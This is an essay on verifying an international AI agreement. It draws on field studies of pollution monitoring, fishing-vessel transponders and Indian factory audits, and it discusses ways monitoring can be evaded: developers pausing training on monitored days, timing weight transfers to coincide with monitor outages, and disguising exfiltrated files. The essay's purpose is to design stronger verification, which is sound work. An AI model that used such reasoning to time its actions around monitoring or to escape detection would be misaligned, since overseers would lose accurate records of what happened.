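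Congress made 25-hour cockpit voice recording compulsory in May 2024. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed in February 2026 with a rule that also covers smaller aircraft and private operators. FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) puts the extra cost of a 25-hour recorder at no more than $5,209 per aircraft. Existing airliners have until 16 May 2030 to comply, according to FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*. Alaska Airlines gave its dispatchers and maintenance controllers checklists for preserving recordings, so the task no longer depends on two pilots who have just been through an emergency.

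Both losses happened because someone had set the retention period without allowing for how long it might take to discover that the recording mattered. An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring operators to keep logs for longer than the longest interval between checks plus the time needed to notice a problem and order preservation. With quarterly inspections and a month for follow-up, that comes to about 120 days. At the upper estimate for the traffic of a 100,000-chip site, 120 days of full network records would need about 410 petabytes of storage, or €7.4 million worth of drives. Any alarm or broken seal should also suspend deletion automatically, since the cockpit recording was lost because preserving it depended on a person pulling a switch.

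A hole in an aircraft's fuselage is obvious at once, and the damaged parts remain as evidence even if the recordings are lost. The theft of a model, by contrast, may be discovered years later or never, so no fixed period for keeping full traffic records is certain to be long enough. Hashes of the traffic take up far less space, so the verifier could keep them permanently. If a suspect file turned up after the full records had been deleted, investigators could still check whether it matched something that had left the building, unless the sender had disguised it.

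## Field studies of how operators behave when unobserved

Regulators who charge a power station for missing readings, or put an observer on a carrier ship, assume that some operators would otherwise take advantage of gaps in monitoring. Researchers have tested that assumption in studies of American air monitors, fishing vessels and Indian factories. Such tests are hard because they usually need a separate way to find out what happened while the official record was blank.

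### Air pollution on a published calendar

US states must keep fine-particle pollution in the air below federal limits. Many monitoring sites collect the particles on filters that staff have to fetch and send to a laboratory, so the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets some sites sample only every sixth day. Sampling every sixth day costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling. The EPA publishes each year's sampling dates in advance.

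Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used 13 years of satellite data to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that were monitored one day in six. The satellite measures how much sunlight the particles block, in squares 10 km wide, at about 10:30 each morning. Pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, similar to the average difference between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another.

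Weather or traffic could explain the gap only if it followed the same six-day cycle. Zou found no gap around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 monitoring sites that later closed, the gap was about 2.1% before closure and disappeared afterwards. These results make any cause other than the monitoring itself unlikely.

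The average gap was small, but it exceeded 7% where the previous month's readings had been above the annual limit. There was no gap where the air had been well within the limit. After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and changed little on the others. This suggests that people had briefly cut pollution for the test rather than moving it to other days.

It is less clear who did this. Local governments face penalties when a county breaks the limit, and on monitored days they were 10% more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which urge people to drive less and save energy. But that increase accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings. Counties with large gaps also tended to have many makers of wood products, which often run below full capacity and can therefore adjust output. An AI developer is at least as flexible, because it can pause a training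 job for a day and resume from a saved snapshot.

At sites that sampled one day in three, the gap was under 0.3% and not statistically significant. Zou suggests that doubling the frequency might remove much of the problem, but he found a response around sites on the one-in-three-day schedule that were far from any daily monitor. The EPA also tended to put more frequent sampling in more polluted areas, so the two groups of sites may have differed in other ways.

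### Monitors that stop on bad days

In Zou's study, people adjusted pollution according to when it was monitored. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) looked instead for agencies that switched off a monitor when they expected bad air. State and local agencies run the monitors, and many also forecast air quality. The EPA typically lets each monitor miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a quarter, or about 23 days. Its rules for these monitors leave missing days out, whereas the power-station rules replace missing readings with cautious estimates.

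Mu and colleagues began by studying a pollution monitor in Jersey City. In September 2013, a politically motivated closure of lanes to the George Washington Bridge caused five days of traffic jams nearby. The monitor recorded nothing for 13 days, its longest break in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction, and Mu and colleagues do not claim that this is false. They instead examined 21 pollution alerts that the city issued between 2007 and 2014. The monitor normally produced data on 88% of scheduled days, but the rate was about 29 percentage points lower on the day of an alert and the day before.

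Mu and colleagues then applied the same test to 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. With so many tests, some monitors would look suspicious by chance, so they repeated the comparison for each monitor with randomly chosen alert dates to see how large a drop chance alone could produce, and corrected for the number of monitors. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. Monitors in counties that broke the federal limits were 64% more likely to be suspicious than those in other counties in the same state.

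When Mu and colleagues asked EPA officials about this, the officials suggested that agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for the polluted days ahead. That could explain the timing, but it doesn't as easily explain why the pattern was more common in counties already struggling to meet pollution limits. Either way, the record is biased. Estimates from other data suggest that at the suspicious monitors, fine particles were above the level of the annual limit on 23% of the missing days. At the other monitors, missing days were no more polluted than recorded ones.

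Mu and colleagues also give a simple model of an agency that decides which days to report. It will report every day only if

Penalty for one missing day ≥ cost of recording it + penalty for one more reported violation

The condition would be hard to apply fairly in an AI treaty. If the penalty for a forbidden training run is severe, the penalty for a missing record would have to be just as severe, and an honest operator with a broken meter would be punished as harshly as a cheat. An independent second sensor is a fairer remedy because it reduces what an operator can gain by disabling the first, so the verifier can keep the penalty for an ordinary fault modest.

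### Fishing vessels that switch off their trackers

Many fishing vessels carry a transponder that broadcasts their position so that other ships can avoid them. Satellites also pick up the signal, and the crew can turn it off. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022) reports 55,368 occasions from 2017 to 2019 when a crew had probably turned off the transponder. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in the waters studied had at least one such gap in their signal. The gaps hid between 3.2% and 6.0% of the vessels' time at sea, depending on how gaps longer than two weeks are counted. The upper figure is about 4.9 million hours.

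A signal can also disappear because too few satellites are overhead or too many ships are broadcasting at once. Welch and colleagues used four filters to separate these cases from deliberate ones:

1. They kept only gaps more than 50 nautical miles from shore, away from crowded coastal waters and the changeover from land-based receivers to satellites.
2. They kept only areas where satellites normally received more than 10 positions per vessel per day.
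3. They dropped gaps shorter than 12 hours, because satellite coverage varies too much over such periods.
4. They counted a gap as deliberate only if satellites had received at least 14 positions from the vessel in the 12 hours before it.

The researchers checked the method against gaps in another satellite company's data that had already been labeled as deliberate or not. It wrongly flagged 3.72% of the gaps that were not deliberate, and 86% of the gaps it flagged were deliberate. If the 86% figure holds for the whole dataset, nearly 8,000 of the 55,368 gaps flagged there were not deliberate.

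Crews that deliberately create a gap in their transponder signal may not be doing anything illegal. American trawlers off Alaska turned off their transponders even though US authorities could still track them through a separate system that crews can't legally disable. They were probably hiding good fishing grounds from competitors, who can't receive that system's signals. Tuna vessels near West Africa and in the Arabian Sea may have been hiding from pirates. More suspiciously, gaps were also common near refrigerated ships that collect catches at sea, and along the edges of foreign waters. The *Oyang 77* disabled its transponder nine times beside Argentina's waters before the coast guard caught it and it faced charges of fishing illegally inside them.

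The Alaskan arrangement is useful for AI because developers also have a lawful reason to avoid being watched, since sensor data could reveal their methods to rivals. If the data goes only to a verifier that keeps it confidential, that reason is weaker, and an unexplained gap is stronger evidence of the operator's intentions. The filters transfer less well, because a verifier guarding model weights can't ignore every gap under 12 hours the way a fishing study can.

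### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Even an auditor who is present may write down the wrong number. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the measurements would usually cost, so some auditors were apparently not taking all of them.

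Their trial covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half to a new system for the audits of 2009 and 2010, with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings again, without notice, usually within a couple of weeks.
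- In the second year, the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also had readings repeated at factories under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of those factories were within the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors' figures were often just below the limit. The table shows the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

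| System | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Factory hires and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, central pay and repeat checks | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such reports by 80%. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group, and the dirtiest factories had made the largest cuts.

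Some firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of 34 in the second year, and the same firm reported higher pollution where the new rules applied. This suggests that the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors. Pollution may have changed in the days between the audit and the repeat measurement, but that would not make auditors' readings cluster just under the limit. Only about 70% of factories submitted a report in a given year, but the share was similar in both groups, and adjusting for the missing factories hardly changed the results.

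The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system received all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, a factory could bribe even a well-paid auditor, and without random assignment, auditors could still attract business through a reputation for leniency. The regulator's powers also mattered. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of these factories, so an honest report could have serious consequences. AI evaluators who work at a company's invitation have no comparable authority behind them.

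Having an outsider assign the auditor may also fail if the auditor and the audited party can do other business together. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines a reform in China that assigned outside firms to run national air-quality stations in cities. Afterwards, a firm's chance of winning other contracts from the local government it monitored rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. Once a firm had such a contract, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6%, but satellite measurements did not change.

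A satellite might miss an improvement confined to the area around a station. However, the authorities also became 44% less likely to take action against polluters near the stations than against those farther away, which makes a real local improvement less plausible. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* also reports that the choice of firm was unrelated to a city's earlier economic or environmental characteristics, so lenient firms are unlikely to have gone to cities where the air was already improving. The growth in contracts came from officials still eligible for promotion, with no effect among those aged 58 or older. An AI agreement that assigns auditors would therefore also need to restrict their other contracts with the developer, such as the one between Anthropic and Accenture.

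### More inspections, little less pollution

While the audit trial was running, the regulator in Gujarat also tested more frequent visits by its own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports that the regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories. According to the working-paper version, those factories were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards, but their compliance rose only slightly. The regulator was no more likely to identify the extreme polluters.

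Duflo and colleagues think the additional inspections achieved little because they went to the wrong factories. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it visited half of the factories less than once a year, and may have visited those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the trial's data, so it is less certain than the finding that doubling inspections achieved little. Penalties may also help explain the result. Duflo and colleagues found in 2014 that the costs of regulation fell largely on extremely polluting factories, so a moderate polluter had little to fear from an extra visit.

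This seems to conflict with the inspection games, in which the inspector does best by being unpredictable. A verifier can reconcile the two by using evidence to decide which sites deserve most attention and chance to decide when to go. It should still visit some sites nobody suspects. The regulator's own information about pollution was poor, and an operator who learned what attracts suspicion could move the violation elsewhere.

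### Predictability, frequency and independence

No study varied all three, and the studies report results on different scales, so any ranking is a judgement. The best comparison is between the two trials in Gujarat, which had the same regulator and ran at the same time. Changing the auditors' incentives clearly reduced pollution, while doubling inspections had only a slight effect. This favours auditor independence over inspection frequency, as long as independence includes checks on the auditors.

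Factories under the new audit system polluted less months later than those under the old one, even though both groups knew the audit dates in advance and could have run their filters harder on the day. Only the repeat checks were unannounced, so neither the auditor nor the factory could plan for them. A verifier of AI compute could copy this cheaply by letting an evaluator arrange ordinary visits with the developer and having a second team rerun a random fifth of the evaluator's checks without notice.

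Frequent observation looks more useful in Zou's results than in the Gujarat inspections. One reason may be that each additional reading from an American site counted towards a legal limit, while an additional visit in Gujarat could end in a citation that cost the factory little. More observation is worth paying for only if the results lead to consequences for the operator.

The order would probably change for violations that leave no trace, because predictability matters more for them than it did in either Indian trial. A factory without proper filters pollutes on most days, so an honest auditor can discover the problem on an announced visit, but no auditor can discover that way that model weights were copied last week.

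### Few developers and rare decisions

These studies detect behaviour that many people repeat many times. Zou's 1.6% is an average over more than a thousand sites and 13 years, and nobody could have seen it at one site in one month. A verifier of frontier AI might watch only four developers, each making a few decisions a year worth hiding.

Suppose each of the four completes five large training runs a year, and innocent faults interrupt monitoring 2% of the time. The verifier could use Mu and colleagues' method to check whether monitoring tends to fail just as a run finishes, when the weights are most valuable. With 20 completions, there is a 33% chance that at least one falls in an innocent outage, so a single overlap would be almost no evidence of evasion. Three would be strong evidence, because chance alone would produce that many in fewer than 1% of years. The method could therefore expose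 repeated secret transfers of weights, but it could not reliably detect a single transfer, which is all a developer would need.

A fall of 0.21 standard deviations in average pollution is a good result for people who breathe the air, even if a few factories continue as before, but a treaty on training runs could fail because of a single violation. The pollution studies also had a second measurement to compare with the official record. Power meters or stored hashes might provide this for computation, but not for copies of the weights.

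It is hard to say whether a large AI developer would be more or less likely to break the rules than a factory in Gujarat. The developer may expect to gain far more from a successful violation than a factory saves on filters, and it is better at disguising one. But it also has hundreds of employees who might report it, and more to lose if they do. None of these studies observed an organisation making a single decision with such high stakes.

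The auditing reform would also be harder to copy, because it relied on having many auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, while OpenAI's November agreements covered four organisations, each with its own speciality. If an outside body assigned evaluators at random from a group that small, a developer would soon get the same one again, and an evaluator who wanted a good working relationship next time would have a reason to be lenient.
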